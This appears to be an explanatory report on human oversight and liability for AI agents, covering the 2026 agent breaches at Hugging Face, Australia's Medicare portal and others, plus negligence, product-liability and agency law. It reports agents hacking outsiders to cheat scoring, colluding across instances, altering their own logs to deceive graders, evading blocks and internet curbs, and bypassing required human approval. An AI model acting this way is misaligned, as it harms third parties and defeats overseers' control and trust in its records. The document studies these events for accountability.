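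Uber settled with members of Herzberg's family within two weeks of the crash. Prosecutors announced in 2019 that they had found no basis for criminal charges against the company. In 2020 a grand jury indicted Vasquez for negligent homicide, and in 2023 she pleaded guilty to endangerment and received three years of supervised probation.

Vasquez was partly responsible. She had a working brake pedal and a duty to watch the road, and the investigators thought an attentive driver would probably have avoided the crash. But Elish's idea fits the fact that only Vasquez faced criminal charges. Uber had given her a long, monotonous task that people are known to do badly, and had removed both the colleague and the braking system that might have made up for a lapse.

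An overseer with no real choice may not feel responsible. Faas, Uth and colleagues (2026), in *Don't blame me*, asked 274 people to monitor a simulated delivery drone through ten emergencies. The screen always listed six actions, but participants could select all six, four, two or only one, depending on their group. In the last emergency, every action led to a crash. Participants with one option felt less responsible than the others, while those with two felt about as responsible as those with six.

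Designers could misuse this finding by adding a useless second option, which might make overseers feel responsible and easier to blame without giving them more control. Faas and colleagues warn against such "pseudo-choices" and argue that they should not satisfy legal requirements for oversight. Their study measured only how people felt after a simulation, but real interfaces can come close to offering a pseudo-choice when the only options are "approve" and "cancel the whole task".

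### Conditions for effective oversight

Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024) note in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* that human operators have sometimes caught automated systems' errors. They say an overseer needs four things to reduce risk: causal power, epistemic access (enough knowledge of the situation), self-control and fitting intentions. The table illustrates each with an invented example about the office manager whose agent paid the wrong supplier.

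| Condition | What it requires | What would satisfy it | What would defeat it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Causal power | She can change what the system does or what follows from it | Payments wait an hour, and she can cancel any of them | The money has gone by the time she sees the notice |
| Epistemic access | She knows enough about the risk and how to prevent it | The screen shows the name on the invoice beside the payee's name and marks the difference | A message that asks only "Pay invoice 1182?" |
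| Self-control | She can decide freely, act on her decision and keep her attention on the task | She reviews 20 selected payments a day, with other work in between | She gets 400 nearly identical requests in an afternoon |
| Fitting intentions | She wants to reduce the risk and has no strong reason to do otherwise | Her employer values a justified delay | She earns a bonus for clearing the queue quickly |

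Sterz and colleagues hold that someone who meets the first three conditions is morally responsible for overseeing the system, and that adding fitting intentions makes the oversight effective. These conditions also help to identify a moral crumple zone. If an overseer lacks the power to intervene or the knowledge to do so sensibly, and did not bring this about, blaming them is unfair, whatever their job title. Vasquez had the power to brake but was inattentive, and the dispute is over how much of that lapse was her own doing and how much came from the job.

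The conditions can conflict. Showing the manager more information gives her more knowledge but takes more of her attention. Having to answer for her decisions may make her more careful, but if she must write a report only when she overrules the agent, she may find it easier to agree with it. An employer could avoid this by also asking her to explain a random sample of her approvals.

Some remedies concern the overseer's job more than the software. Sterz and colleagues suggest training that exposes overseers to the system's errors, and having people form their own view of a case before they see the system's answer. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025), which draws on workshops and research into job design, adds that the work should be stimulating and feel meaningful. That is hard to arrange if the job consists of waiting for a rare mistake.

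Sterz and colleagues deliberately do not say how much power or knowledge the four conditions require, because a tool that sorts university applications needs different controls from a factory robot. A deployer can partly answer this by measuring how well its overseers catch errors. Airports test their security staff by inserting fake weapons into X-ray images, and Anthropic's experiment used much the same method. The wholesaler could occasionally put a harmless fake payment with the wrong name in the manager's queue and record whether she stops it. If she catches one in twenty, her approval offers little protection, and the wholesaler should restrict the agent's payments in a way that doesn't depend on her noticing errors.

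## Who answered for the 2026 breaches by AI agents?

In the spring and summer of 2026, AI agents built by OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta broke into the computers of organisations that had no part in building or using the agents. Most of the agents were being tested on their hacking ability, but none of the companies had meant them to attack outsiders.

In Bovens's sense, a company is accountable for such a breach only if it must answer to a forum that may impose consequences. All three companies explained themselves to some extent, but they mostly chose when to speak and what to say. Authorities with the power to demand answers became involved later, if at all. The delays in the table run from the first unauthorised access.

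| Breach | Who gave an account | Its explanation | Whom it told, and after how long | Consequences by the end of November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face, 11–13 July | OpenAI | Unintended behaviour by its models, and weak security | Hugging Face after 9 days, the public after 10, full report after 46 | Pauses in training, Senate and state inquiries, a lawsuit by California |
| Australian Medicare statistics portal, 18 June | OpenAI | Its models "took actions we did not intend" | The Australian government after 84 days; the government told the public after 98 | A taskforce, a forensic investigation and a parliamentary hearing |
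| Three organisations, in tests dating back to April | Anthropic | Misconfigured tests | The public on 30 July, after 91 to 120 days if the first breach was in April | A pause in some tests and training; no penalty reported |
| One company | Meta | A misconfiguration in tests run by a contractor, Irregular | The public on 6 August | No penalty reported |

### OpenAI and Hugging Face

Hugging Face runs a website where developers share AI models and datasets. On 16 July it announced that an autonomous AI agent had broken into its systems. According to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*, it had reported the attack to law enforcement without knowing who was responsible, and five days later OpenAI said its models were responsible. OpenAI had been testing how well its models could exploit software weaknesses, and had switched off some of their safeguards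 to measure their full ability. The agents broke into Hugging Face's systems to find information that would help them pass the test.

The damage seems to have been limited. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face* reports that Hugging Face found the agents had opened only five customer datasets, all apparently connected with tests of this kind. Hugging Face also found two flaws in its software that the agents had exploited.

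OpenAI and the State of California, which is suing it, disagree about who first noticed the attack. In its technical report of 26 August, OpenAI says it detected suspicious activity on its own network on 19 July and told Hugging Face the next day. According to the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, OpenAI has said that it learned of the attack from Hugging Face. The two accounts may describe different moments, since OpenAI contacted Hugging Face about exposed login details before it concluded that its own agents were probably behind the attack. In both accounts, nobody at OpenAI stopped the attack while it was happening, and Hugging Face announced it before OpenAI knew that its agents were involved.

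Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), published the same day as the technical report, pointed out that OpenAI had missed earlier chances to act. In late May, an OpenAI team saw an agent using an unauthorised message board and noticed that agents had reached the internet without permission. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alert. Staff traced the activity to a hacking test, and the on-call responders advised that there was no need to stop it. After a second alert on 5 July, responders shut down an internal system that they found agents had taken over. OpenAI made some fixes and resumed the tests on 7 July, four days before the attack on Hugging Face began.

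This history makes it hard to argue that the breach was unforeseeable. By 5 July OpenAI knew that its agents would break into systems to achieve their goals, though it could not have predicted that they would choose Hugging Face. OpenAI accepts that, with hindsight, it could have responded sooner to some of the early signals. The need for hindsight is a fair excuse for May, when a few odd messages may not have looked dangerous, but a weaker one for the decision to restart the tests in July.

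The technical report also adds to the evidence on human oversight. The on-call staff could have ended the test in June, so they had what Sterz and colleagues call causal power. But they seem to have lacked epistemic access, because they saw what the agents were doing without understanding what it could lead to. OpenAI writes that the leaders responsible for responding to incidents also did not see the importance of the agents' messages to each other.

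### Did anyone direct the attack?

OpenAI called the breach a "warning shot" and evidence that capable agents can take dangerous actions "that no human directed". California calls the breach "entirely foreseeable", because OpenAI chose to test models it knew to be dangerous in a flawed environment. The Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026) quotes both descriptions. Both can be true, because no person picked Hugging Face as a target, but people at OpenAI decided to build the models, remove the safeguards, launch tens of thousands of agents and carry on after the alerts.

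OpenAI built the models, put them to use and gave them their tasks, so it was the developer, deployer and user. This makes responsibility easier to assign than in the wholesaler's case, where five parties could blame each other. Whether OpenAI took enough care is still disputed.

The best evidence about the agents themselves comes from an outside study, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), which examined records of the agents' actions and written reasoning. Wijk and Cotra work at METR and Greenblatt is chief scientist at Redwood Research, both independent research organisations. The investigators found that about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to keep apart, had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of these agents took part in the attack. OpenAI had mistakenly given an impossible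 task to many of the agents that first looked for ways to cheat. The investigators concluded that the agents mainly wanted to learn how the automatic scoring worked so that they could fool it.

Early reports made the agents sound less aware of what they were doing. In July, Fortune (2026) wrote that the models were just completing a task and quoted Adrien Carreira, who helped write Hugging Face's own report, saying the agent "wasn't trying to break things". Wijk and colleagues found that agents recognised that the attack was unethical and outside their task, but joined because they thought it would help other agents cheat. This does not make the agents culpable on most of the philosophical accounts, but it affects what OpenAI has to fix. Clearer instructions might have been enough if the agents had misunderstood the limits of the test, but they seem to have understood the limits and ignored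 them.

OpenAI drew a similar lesson. It concluded that the breach was as much a failure of alignment as of security, according to the cybersecurity news site CyberScoop. Because that conclusion partly blames the models' dispositions, OpenAI has to do more than promise better security. It also has to explain why it trained the models that way and why it kept running them.

### The Medicare portal

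On 18 June, an OpenAI agent looking for figures on public medical spending in Australia tried a portal that gives researchers statistics from Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme. The portal blocked some of its requests, and the agent found a way around the block. Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal* reports that the agent reached public and non-public files. OpenAI said these included aggregate health statistics and internal file names, and that it had found no evidence of access to patient records.

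Prime Minister Anthony Albanese called the breach "obviously unacceptable", while his deputy, Richard Marles, described its impact as relatively minor. California's complaint refers to attacks on foreign government databases that store "sensitive health information". If this means the Medicare portal, it is a much stronger description than that of Albanese, who called the portal non-sensitive.

OpenAI notified the government on 10 September, 84 days after the breach. Albanese said he was deeply disappointed by the delay, and he conveyed Australia's "extreme concern" to OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, as Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) reports.

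The 84 days combine two problems. OpenAI found the breach in a review of its models' behaviour that it started after the Hugging Face attack. It traced that attack to its own agents on 20 July, so probably nobody at OpenAI was looking for the first 32 days, which was a failure to monitor its agents. Over the other 52 days, OpenAI had to find the breach in its records, confirm it and decide to report it. It reported promptly if it found the breach on 5 September, but kept a government waiting for more than six weeks if it found it on 25 July. A rule that required companies to report a breach within a few days of discovering it would shorten only the delay between discovery and report.

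The Australian government had to answer for its systems' failure to detect the intrusion and for taking another 14 days to tell the public. Albanese said the investigation would examine why nobody had noticed the intrusion. The government set up a taskforce to review how it handles incidents involving AI, and the minister responsible asked for the data to be moved from the ageing portal to a better-protected one. Parliament held a hearing on 6 October. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) later described emails and texts that showed delays and worries in Canberra.

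This case therefore involved two accountability relations. Ministers answered to a parliament that can question and ultimately remove them. OpenAI answered to a foreign government that learned of the breach only because OpenAI reported it. Albanese made the agent sound like a trespasser when he said it "didn't accept 'no' for an answer", but he complained to Altman.

### Misconfigured tests at Anthropic and Meta

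Anthropic disclosed on 30 July that its models had breached three organisations during misconfigured tests dating back to April (Anadolu Agency, *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests*, 2026). A week later, Meta said that one of its models had reached the internet and hacked another company. Meta attributed this to a "misconfiguration" during cybersecurity tests by Irregular, an independent company Meta had hired, according to an Associated Press story republished by SHOOTonline.

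To call something a misconfiguration is to admit that people had control, since somebody chose the wrong setting or failed to check it. These explanations therefore attribute more responsibility to people than OpenAI's phrase about actions that no human directed. But they are incomplete, because a wrong setting can explain how a model could reach another company's computers but not why it attacked them. If the test led the model to believe that every system it could reach was part of the exercise, the fault lies mainly with whoever designed the test. If the model had reason to think that the target was real, correcting the setting does not fix the more serious problem, which is that the model attacked anyway.

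Meta's account also divides control between two companies. Irregular ran the tests and was presumably in the best position to notice a wrong setting. Meta supplied the model, hired Irregular and could have required checks before the tests began. This is a small version of the problem of many hands. It should be easier to solve than most, because a contract between the two companies could specify who had to check what. But the company that the model hacked was not a party to any such contract. From its point of view, Meta's model did the damage, and Meta should still have to answer for that even if a contractor ran the tests.

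### The outside investigation

OpenAI asked METR and Redwood to investigate the Hugging Face attack, and they published a 91-page report on the same day as OpenAI's own 37-page report. The terms of the investigation, which Wijk and colleagues set out in unusual detail, matter because OpenAI has since cited independent reports in its defence.

The investigators worked at OpenAI's offices for six days in total and took no payment. OpenAI gave them more than a thousand unredacted transcripts and answered their questions. It could remove any non-public information from their report except a general description of the investigation's scope and terms. But the investigators could state whether OpenAI had removed anything important, and they wrote that it had not, apart from omissions marked in the text. In response to OpenAI's comments on the draft, they made corrections and changes in emphasis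 and tone.

The limits on scope were more serious than the redactions. Fortune (2026) noted in August that OpenAI had asked the investigators to look only at events between 7 and 13 July. Wijk and colleagues write that the subjects they did not cover include the earlier incidents in training, OpenAI's own investigation and its plans to prevent a repeat. They did not see OpenAI's report before it came out or check its claims. They could therefore establish what the agents did during the attack, but not whether OpenAI should have prevented it. The decisions that bear most on OpenAI's fault, such as letting the test continue on 27 June, fell outside the main period they studied.

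The agents also tried to alter the records of their own actions to deceive the automatic scoring. They succeeded in parts of about 7 per cent of the transcripts that the investigators checked. All the alterations that Wijk and colleagues saw were small, but any account of an agent's conduct depends on such records, so a developer needs to keep a copy that the agent cannot change.

According to The Decoder, METR has since said that a full investigation would establish which safeguards were active, whether particular training had encouraged the behaviour and whether the developer's planned remedies would address the causes. METR thinks this could take weeks or months, and that a narrower inquiry can supply basic facts sooner. The August report is an example of the narrower kind. The National Transportation Safety Board's investigation of the Tempe crash was closer to a full one, because the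 Board examined Uber's management as well as the car and did not need Uber's invitation.

### Pauses, inquiries and a lawsuit

The companies imposed the first consequences on themselves. Axios's *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI paused part of its training for two weeks in August. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), Anthropic announced that it had halted outside cybersecurity tests and paused its riskier training for several weeks. Both companies lost time in a competitive market, but they decided for themselves when it was safe to start again.

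OpenAI's new precautions did not prevent another escape on 20 September, when an agent in training reached the internet and consulted an outside chatbot. California alleges that OpenAI detected this within minutes but that nothing automatically stopped the run, which continued for two more hours until human reviewers intervened. OpenAI then announced a much wider pause for its most capable models (Press Trust of India, *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs*, 2026).

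Hugging Face could have sued OpenAI but said it would not. Its chief executive, Clément Delangue, had already said he saw no malicious intent on OpenAI's part. The decision may suit both companies, but it means no judge will hear the case from the victim's side. Only public authorities could then compel OpenAI to answer questions.

On 3 August, the attorneys general of 15 US states demanded an explanation from OpenAI, according to the Iowa Attorney General's *Attorney General Brenna Bird Leads Coalition Demanding Transparency from OpenAI* (2026). Senator Josh Hawley opened an inquiry in September, as Axios reported in *OpenAI faces Senate probe into Hugging Face breach* (2026), and a Senate subcommittee heard evidence on 30 September.

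On the same day, an official at the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection and competition agency, confirmed that the agency was investigating OpenAI, Anthropic and other AI companies (Reuters, *FTC opens probe into AI giants including Anthropic and OpenAI*, 2026). Axios's *FTC probes OpenAI, Anthropic over AI safety* (2026) reports that the investigation had begun before OpenAI disclosed its part in the Hugging Face attack, so it should not be counted as a result of the attack.

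California went furthest. Its attorney general, Rob Bonta, opened a formal investigation in September, issued a subpoena and sued OpenAI on 16 November. Mint's *Trouble mounts for OpenAI* describes the suit as the first by a state specifically over the alleged cyberattacks. The state claims that OpenAI misled the public about its safety precautions, broke California's law against unfair competition and created a public nuisance, meaning a danger to a considerable number of people. It wants a court to order OpenAI to change how it develops and tests its models and to give up any profits from the alleged misconduct.

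The state also seeks penalties of $2,500 from each defendant for each violation. If a court counted one violation for each of 80 incidents, the two OpenAI companies named in the suit would together pay $400,000, which would hardly deter a large AI developer. The total could be far higher if the court counted misleading statements to individual customers. Still, the order to change its practices could matter more to OpenAI than the fines. No court has ruled on the allegations, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures*.

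### Did voluntary disclosure work?

The companies have a reasonable case that it did. Hugging Face had contained the attack but could not tell whose agents were responsible until OpenAI came forward. The Australian government did not know about the Medicare breach until OpenAI found it in its own records. OpenAI also published facts that were bad for its reputation, including the advice not to stop the test in June. By comparison, the operator of the OpenClaw agent went unidentified for over a week.

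Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026) quotes OpenAI's spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, responding to the lawsuit by describing an "extensive and transparent effort" that included technical and independent reports and stronger safeguards. In September OpenAI also adopted a policy of disclosing incidents "even when significance is uncertain". Wijk and colleagues, who had no financial interest in praising OpenAI, called their investigation an excellent precedent. Pusateri objected that the suit singles OpenAI out for a problem that every major AI developer has identified. The breaches at Anthropic and Meta partly support this objection, although Bonta said in September that his office was examining Anthropic too, according to TheWrap's *California Sues OpenAI Over Alleged AI Cyberattacks, Safety Failures*.

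The California case provides the best evidence against relying on voluntary disclosure. The state says that OpenAI had publicly reported 27 incidents in which it lost control of its agents, but told investigators that there had been more than 80. Not all of them were successful attacks, most may have been harmless, and a company may have good reason not to announce every test in which an agent did something forbidden. But outsiders cannot judge which incidents were harmless without the details, and the California Attorney General alleges that OpenAI refused to provide them. OpenAI says that it has engaged constructively with his office. Even if it has, the public learned the larger number only because an authority with legal powers had asked.

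By Bovens's definition, OpenAI gave an account of the Hugging Face attack within weeks but did not face a forum with full powers until months later. METR and Redwood could ask questions but could not judge OpenAI's precautions or impose consequences. Hugging Face could have sued but chose not to. The 15 attorneys general could demand answers, and California has now asked a court to judge them. The suit makes OpenAI accountable in this sense even if OpenAI wins, because it may have consequences. For Anthropic and Meta, the Federal Trade Commission's investigation is the nearest equivalent so far.

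None of these forums had an agreed standard for how securely a developer must contain an agent during tests. California relies partly on OpenAI's own policies, which the state says the company broke. That is a sensible start, because OpenAI can hardly object to its own rules, but this approach could reward developers that promise less.

No individual has publicly answered for the decisions at OpenAI. Its technical report refers to "on-call response staff" and "leaders" without naming them. There is good reason not to name the people on duty on 27 June, since anonymity protects them from becoming a moral crumple zone like the safety driver in Tempe. But protecting them is a poor reason to leave out who had the authority to restart the tests on 7 July and what that person knew about the two alerts.

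The lawsuit may also make other companies more cautious about what they publish, since California's case draws on facts that OpenAI itself disclosed. A developer that finds a breach nobody else has noticed could conclude that keeping quiet is safer. The Medicare breach would have been easy to hide, because the government's systems had not detected it and the agent had left the patients' records alone.

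## Who is liable under existing law when an AI agent causes harm?

Hugging Face could have sued OpenAI over the July attack, but not the agents themselves. Only a legal person, meaning a human or an organisation such as a company, can owe compensation, and an AI agent is neither. Anyone harmed by an agent must therefore find a person or organisation behind it and a legal reason why that party should pay. There are five main routes. The details differ between countries, and most examples below come from common-law countries such as the United States, Canada and Singapore, where judges develop much of the law case by case.

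| Route | What someone must prove | What autonomy or generality makes harder |
|---|---|---|
| Negligence | The defendant owed the claimant a duty of care, fell short of it and so caused a loss of a foreseeable type | Deciding what reasonable care requires and which types of harm were foreseeable |
| Product liability | A product was defective and the defect caused the harm | Calling software a product, and finding a defect in something with no single purpose |
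| Agency | The agent had the principal's actual or apparent authority, or the principal accepted the act afterwards | Showing that the principal authorised a step that no person chose |
| Contract | The parties had a binding agreement, one of them broke it and the other lost by it | Establishing what anybody knew or intended when software made the deal |
| Computer crime | A person intentionally gained access to a computer without authorisation | Showing that any person intended the access |

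### Blaming the software

Air Canada came close to blaming its own chatbot for giving a customer wrong information. In November 2022, Jake Moffatt asked the chatbot on the airline's website about reduced fares for bereaved relatives after his grandmother died. It told him he could buy an ordinary ticket and claim the reduction later, which was not the airline's policy. Air Canada refused to pay him the difference, and he took the dispute to British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which hears small claims.

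The airline argued that it was not liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. In 2024, the tribunal interpreted this as a claim that the chatbot was a separate legal entity, and called it "a remarkable submission". The airline was responsible for what the chatbot told people because the chatbot was part of its website.

Moffatt won on a form of negligence called negligent misrepresentation. The law firm Lerners lists the five elements that the tribunal found: Air Canada owed him a duty of care, the chatbot's statement was wrong or misleading, the airline made it negligently, he relied on it, and he lost money as a result. *Airline ordered to compensate a B.C. man* (Thompson, 2024) reports that he received $650.88 in damages. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada, 2024 BCCRT 149* (2024), the legal scholar Steve Hedley described the ruling as a low-level decision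 with a rather superficial analysis. It does not bind higher courts, and the chatbot only gave information, whereas an AI agent might have bought the ticket. But a company would probably not have less responsibility for software that can also spend its customers' money.

California has ruled out a similar argument by statute. Under AB 316, in force since 1 January 2026, a defendant who developed, modified or used an AI system cannot argue in its defence that the system caused the harm autonomously. It can still dispute causation or foreseeability, or argue that somebody else was at fault. If a company had sold the agent that deleted an engineer's backups, it could not argue in a Californian court that the agent acted by itself, but it could argue that it had taken reasonable care and could not have foreseen the deletion. AB 316 does not settle Andreas Matthias's harder case, in which nobody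 could have foreseen the harm.

### Negligence

Most claims by strangers would be for negligence. The claimant must show that the defendant owed them a duty of care and failed to take reasonable care, and that this failure caused the loss. The claim also fails if the loss is too "remote", which roughly means that a reasonable person would not have foreseen harm of that type.

Courts have already decided how specific a defendant's foresight must be. In *Hughes v Lord Advocate*, a 1963 British case, workmen left paraffin lamps around an open manhole. A boy knocked one into the hole, and it exploded and burned him badly. The House of Lords held that foreseeable burns from a lamp were enough for liability, even though the explosion was unforeseeable.

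*Legal Responsibility for AI Agents* (2026) considers how existing law applies to AI agents. This discussion paper comes from a working group convened by Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA). The group's more than 20 members were mostly lawyers and academics, with some officials and employees of companies including OpenAI, Google and Meta. In one example, a trading agent steals from other users' accounts. The company that deployed it may not have foreseen theft, but it should have foreseen that the agent might lose people money, perhaps through bad trades. On this reasoning, the company can be liable because the type of loss was foreseeable, even if the way it happened was not.

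This helps claimants, but much depends on how broadly a court describes the type of harm. "Financial loss" is foreseeable for almost any agent with access to money, while "loss through theft by the agent" may not be. Some members of the group went further and suggested that, since everybody knows agents can behave unpredictably, anyone who builds or uses one should be treated as having foreseen whatever harm it causes. If courts accepted that, foreseeability would no longer limit liability. The paper itself notes that foreseeability would remain a problem unless the claimant could name a defined type of harm.

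The standard of care is also uncertain. In a real case that a member described to the group, an agent had fixed a fault in a company's software but needed approval from the head of engineering to release the fix. The head of engineering was off work in another time zone, so the agent bypassed the requirement and released the fix. The company's approval rule was sensible, but whether the company took reasonable care depends on whether a careful company would also have made it technically impossible to release the fix without approval. There is not yet much settled practice for judging that.

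### An agent told to book a class

The paper's main example, which is invented, shows how a negligence claim might go. Alice uses a personal assistant agent sold by a company, Y. She gives it a link to a document that contains her name, phone number and card details and is stored by a cloud company, Z. With each new task, she tells the agent to ask her before doing anything sensitive or high-impact. In its terms, Y warns that the agent may take unexpected actions and holds users responsible for whatever it does.

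Alice asks the agent to sign her up for a popular class that opens for booking at midnight. At midnight, Z's service is down for maintenance. In its written reasoning, the agent considers asking Alice but concludes that she is asleep and that the class might soon be full. It hacks into Z's servers to get the document. The intrusion disrupts Z's service further, and the agent accidentally makes other customers' documents public. Some of those customers then lose money to identity thieves.

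The working group did not give a verdict on each party, so some of the answers here are inferences from its discussion.

| Party | Did it owe Z and the strangers a duty? | Did it breach that duty? | Did the breach cause the loss? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model developer | Uncertain: harm was foreseeable, but it had no direct relationship with them | Yes, if it neglected training against illegal acts or hid known weaknesses | Possibly, but it is hard to trace one decision to one part of the training |
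| Maker of the browser tool | Uncertain, for the same reason | Probably not, because the tool correctly carried out the agent's clicks | Only if it should have blocked the steps that the agent used |
| Company Y | Uncertain, though it designed the system and its safeguards | Yes, if it tested the agent poorly or gave Alice no effective way to require approval | Probably, if an enforced approval step would have stopped the agent |
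| Alice | Uncertain | Probably not, by the standard of a reasonable user without technical training | Probably not, because the agent disregarded the instruction she gave |
| Cloud company Z | Probably yes, to the customers whose documents it stored | Probably not, because its security met the industry's standard | Only if better security would have kept the agent out |

Every entry in the "duty" column is uncertain except Z's. Before recognising a duty, Singapore's courts require foreseeable damage and "proximity", a close enough relationship between the parties, and then consider whether policy reasons count against a duty. Y could argue that if it owed a duty to Z, it might also owe one to everybody whose computers the agent could reach, which would be an enormous class of people. The counterargument is that Y sells the agent for use on exactly those computers and can keep updating it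 after the sale. The size of the class also cannot rule out a duty by itself, because a driver owes a duty to every other road user.

The claimants' case on breach also looks strongest against Y. Alice's safeguard was an instruction in a prompt, which the agent could override if following it risked missing the class. Y could have built the approval step into the software so that it did not depend on the agent's judgment. It may be unreasonable to expect Alice to do more, since watching a general-purpose agent all night would defeat the purpose of having one.

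Y's best remaining argument is that the harm was too remote. The group thought a break-in was arguably an abnormal escalation for an agent that makes restaurant bookings. But its paper appeared in May 2026, before OpenAI disclosed the breach of Australia's Medicare portal. A company that sells a similar assistant now will find it harder to call such behaviour unforeseeable.

Even so, Z and its customers could lose. They may be unable to obtain the evidence or afford experts to interpret it. Even an apparent confession in the agent's written reasoning may be unreliable, because such explanations do not always reflect how a model reached its decision. Members disagreed about whether this difficulty of proof was ordinary or greater than any that courts have faced. If every party took reasonable care, nobody is negligent, and the people who suffered the loss bear it. Most of the group still thought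 the common law could deal with many cases involving AI agents.

### Product liability

A claimant in a product liability case must show that the product was defective and that the defect caused the harm, but doesn't usually have to show that the manufacturer was careless. American law recognises three kinds of defect: a fault in making a particular item, an unsafe design, and a failure to warn.

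American courts have often treated software as a service or as information, which would put it outside product liability rules, but this is changing. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida let product liability claims proceed over the design of Character.AI, an app for conversations with invented characters. Singapore's product liability rules cover only narrow groups of goods and do not extend to losses from AI.

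A design defect is hard to define for a general-purpose agent, because there is no list of things it should do safely. Under one test, a product is defective if it is less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect, but consumers may have no clear expectations of a product that can attempt almost anything. Under another, it is defective if a reasonable alternative design would have reduced the danger. The second test suits the class-booking case better, because Z would have to show only that Y could have installed an approval step at reasonable cost, not explain why the model hacked.

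A Florida jury applied product liability law to a partly automated car. On 25 April 2019, George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S through Key Largo using Autopilot, which steers and controls speed but requires the driver's attention. He bent down to look for a phone he had dropped, and the car went through an intersection at about 62 miles per hour. It hit a parked SUV and the two people standing beside it, killing Naibel Benavides Leon and injuring Dillon Angulo.

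In August 2025 the jury found Tesla 33 per cent responsible and McGee 67 per cent responsible, as Claims Journal's *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash* (2026) reports.

| Part of the award against Tesla | Sum |
|---|---|
| Compensation to Benavides's estate | $19.5 million |
| Compensation to Angulo | $23.1 million |
| Punitive damages | $200 million |
| Total | $242.6 million |

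The two compensation sums are Tesla's one-third share of the full amounts. Punitive damages, which punish the defendant and deter others from similar conduct, make up more than four-fifths of the total. Judge Beth Bloom upheld the verdict in February 2026, and Tesla appealed to the Eleventh Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers Florida. The appeal was pending that summer, according to *Benavides v. Tesla, Inc* (2026), a case-tracking page from the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business group.

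Tesla has influential supporters. The Chamber objects that the verdict would require carmakers to adopt safety features that are not industry standard. Washington Legal Foundation's *WLF Asks Eleventh Circuit to Reverse Punitive Damages Award Against Tesla* (2026) argues that punitive damages have no basis when the jury put most of the blame on the driver. The attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia want the court to throw out the judgment or at least limit the punitive damages to three times the compensation, according to Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla’s $243M Autopilot crash verdict*.

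The Foundation's argument is not strong in that form. Punitive damages depend on how badly the defendant itself behaved, and a company can behave very badly while causing only a third of the harm. Whether Tesla did is a separate question that may decide the appeal. The Chamber's objection matters more for AI agents. If a developer had to provide only the safeguards its competitors provide, a whole industry could keep the standard low by doing little. If the verdict stands, it will show that a supervisor's inattention need not excuse the company that gave them the job of supervising. After the crash in Tempe, by contrast, only the safety driver faced criminal charges.

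### The EU's revised Product Liability Directive

The European Union's revised Product Liability Directive, which member states must apply from 9 December 2026, explicitly treats software as a product. According to IMDA's paper, it covers AI systems placed on the market or put into service after that date. Free, open-source software is exempt unless someone supplies it commercially, but a company that builds it into a commercial product is liable for that product.

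A product is defective under the directive if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. Courts must consider how people can reasonably be expected to use the product and any ability it has to keep learning. Considering expected use may help people harmed by general-purpose models. For example, the developer of the assistant that sorted a medical practice's messages could hardly deny that receptionists were likely to use it that way.

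The rules cover updates because software changes after its sale. A manufacturer can normally avoid liability if the product was probably safe when it went on sale, unless the defect came from an update under its control or from its failure to supply an update needed for safety. A company that substantially modifies a product outside the original manufacturer's control counts as a manufacturer itself. A firm that removes the safeguards from an open-weight model and sells the result could therefore be liable for the danger it added.

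Claimants also get help with evidence, which partly offsets the usual advantage of the party that holds the logs. A claimant with a plausible case can ask the court to order the manufacturer to disclose what it knows, and if the manufacturer refuses, the court presumes that the product was defective. The court can also presume a defect, or a link between the defect and the harm, if technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult and the claimant shows that the defect or link is likely. The manufacturer may then try to prove the opposite.

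But the directive would do little for the victims in the class-booking case. Only human beings can claim under it, which excludes Z. It covers death, injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damage to property, and the destruction or corruption of data that the victim did not use professionally. Purely financial loss and invasion of privacy do not qualify by themselves, so customers who lost money to identity thieves would have to claim under another law. The directive is therefore most useful when an AI system physically injures someone, but office and shopping agents typically cause financial harm. Manufacturers can also argue that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge of the time, although member states may restrict this defence.

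### Agency law

A company is often bound by what its human agents do, so agency law looks like a natural model for AI agents. An agent's act can bind the principal, here the company, in three ways. The agent has actual authority if the principal's words or conduct give it reason to believe that the principal wants the act done. It has apparent authority if the principal's words or conduct lead a third party to reasonably believe that the agent is authorised. The principal can also ratify an unauthorised act by accepting it afterwards, knowing the important facts.

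Suppose a hotel tells its purchasing agent to reorder towels for up to $500, and the agent orders $5,000 worth of bathrobes from the usual supplier. The agent had no actual authority to place that order. The supplier might rely on apparent authority if the hotel had given the agent its trade account and always paid such orders without complaint. If the manager hears about the order and puts the bathrobes in the guest rooms, the hotel has ratified the purchase.

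A human agent's actual authority depends partly on what the agent reasonably believed, and it is doubtful whether software believes anything. Traditional agency law also requires the agent to be a person. Apparent authority is easier to adapt because it depends on the hotel's conduct and the supplier's belief. IMDA's working group briefly considered whether a deployer could be liable for an agent's actions because it had authorised them, but chose to focus on contract and negligence. None of the three doctrines would help Z much, because Alice had not authorised a break-in, nobody at Z thought she had, and she did not approve of it later.

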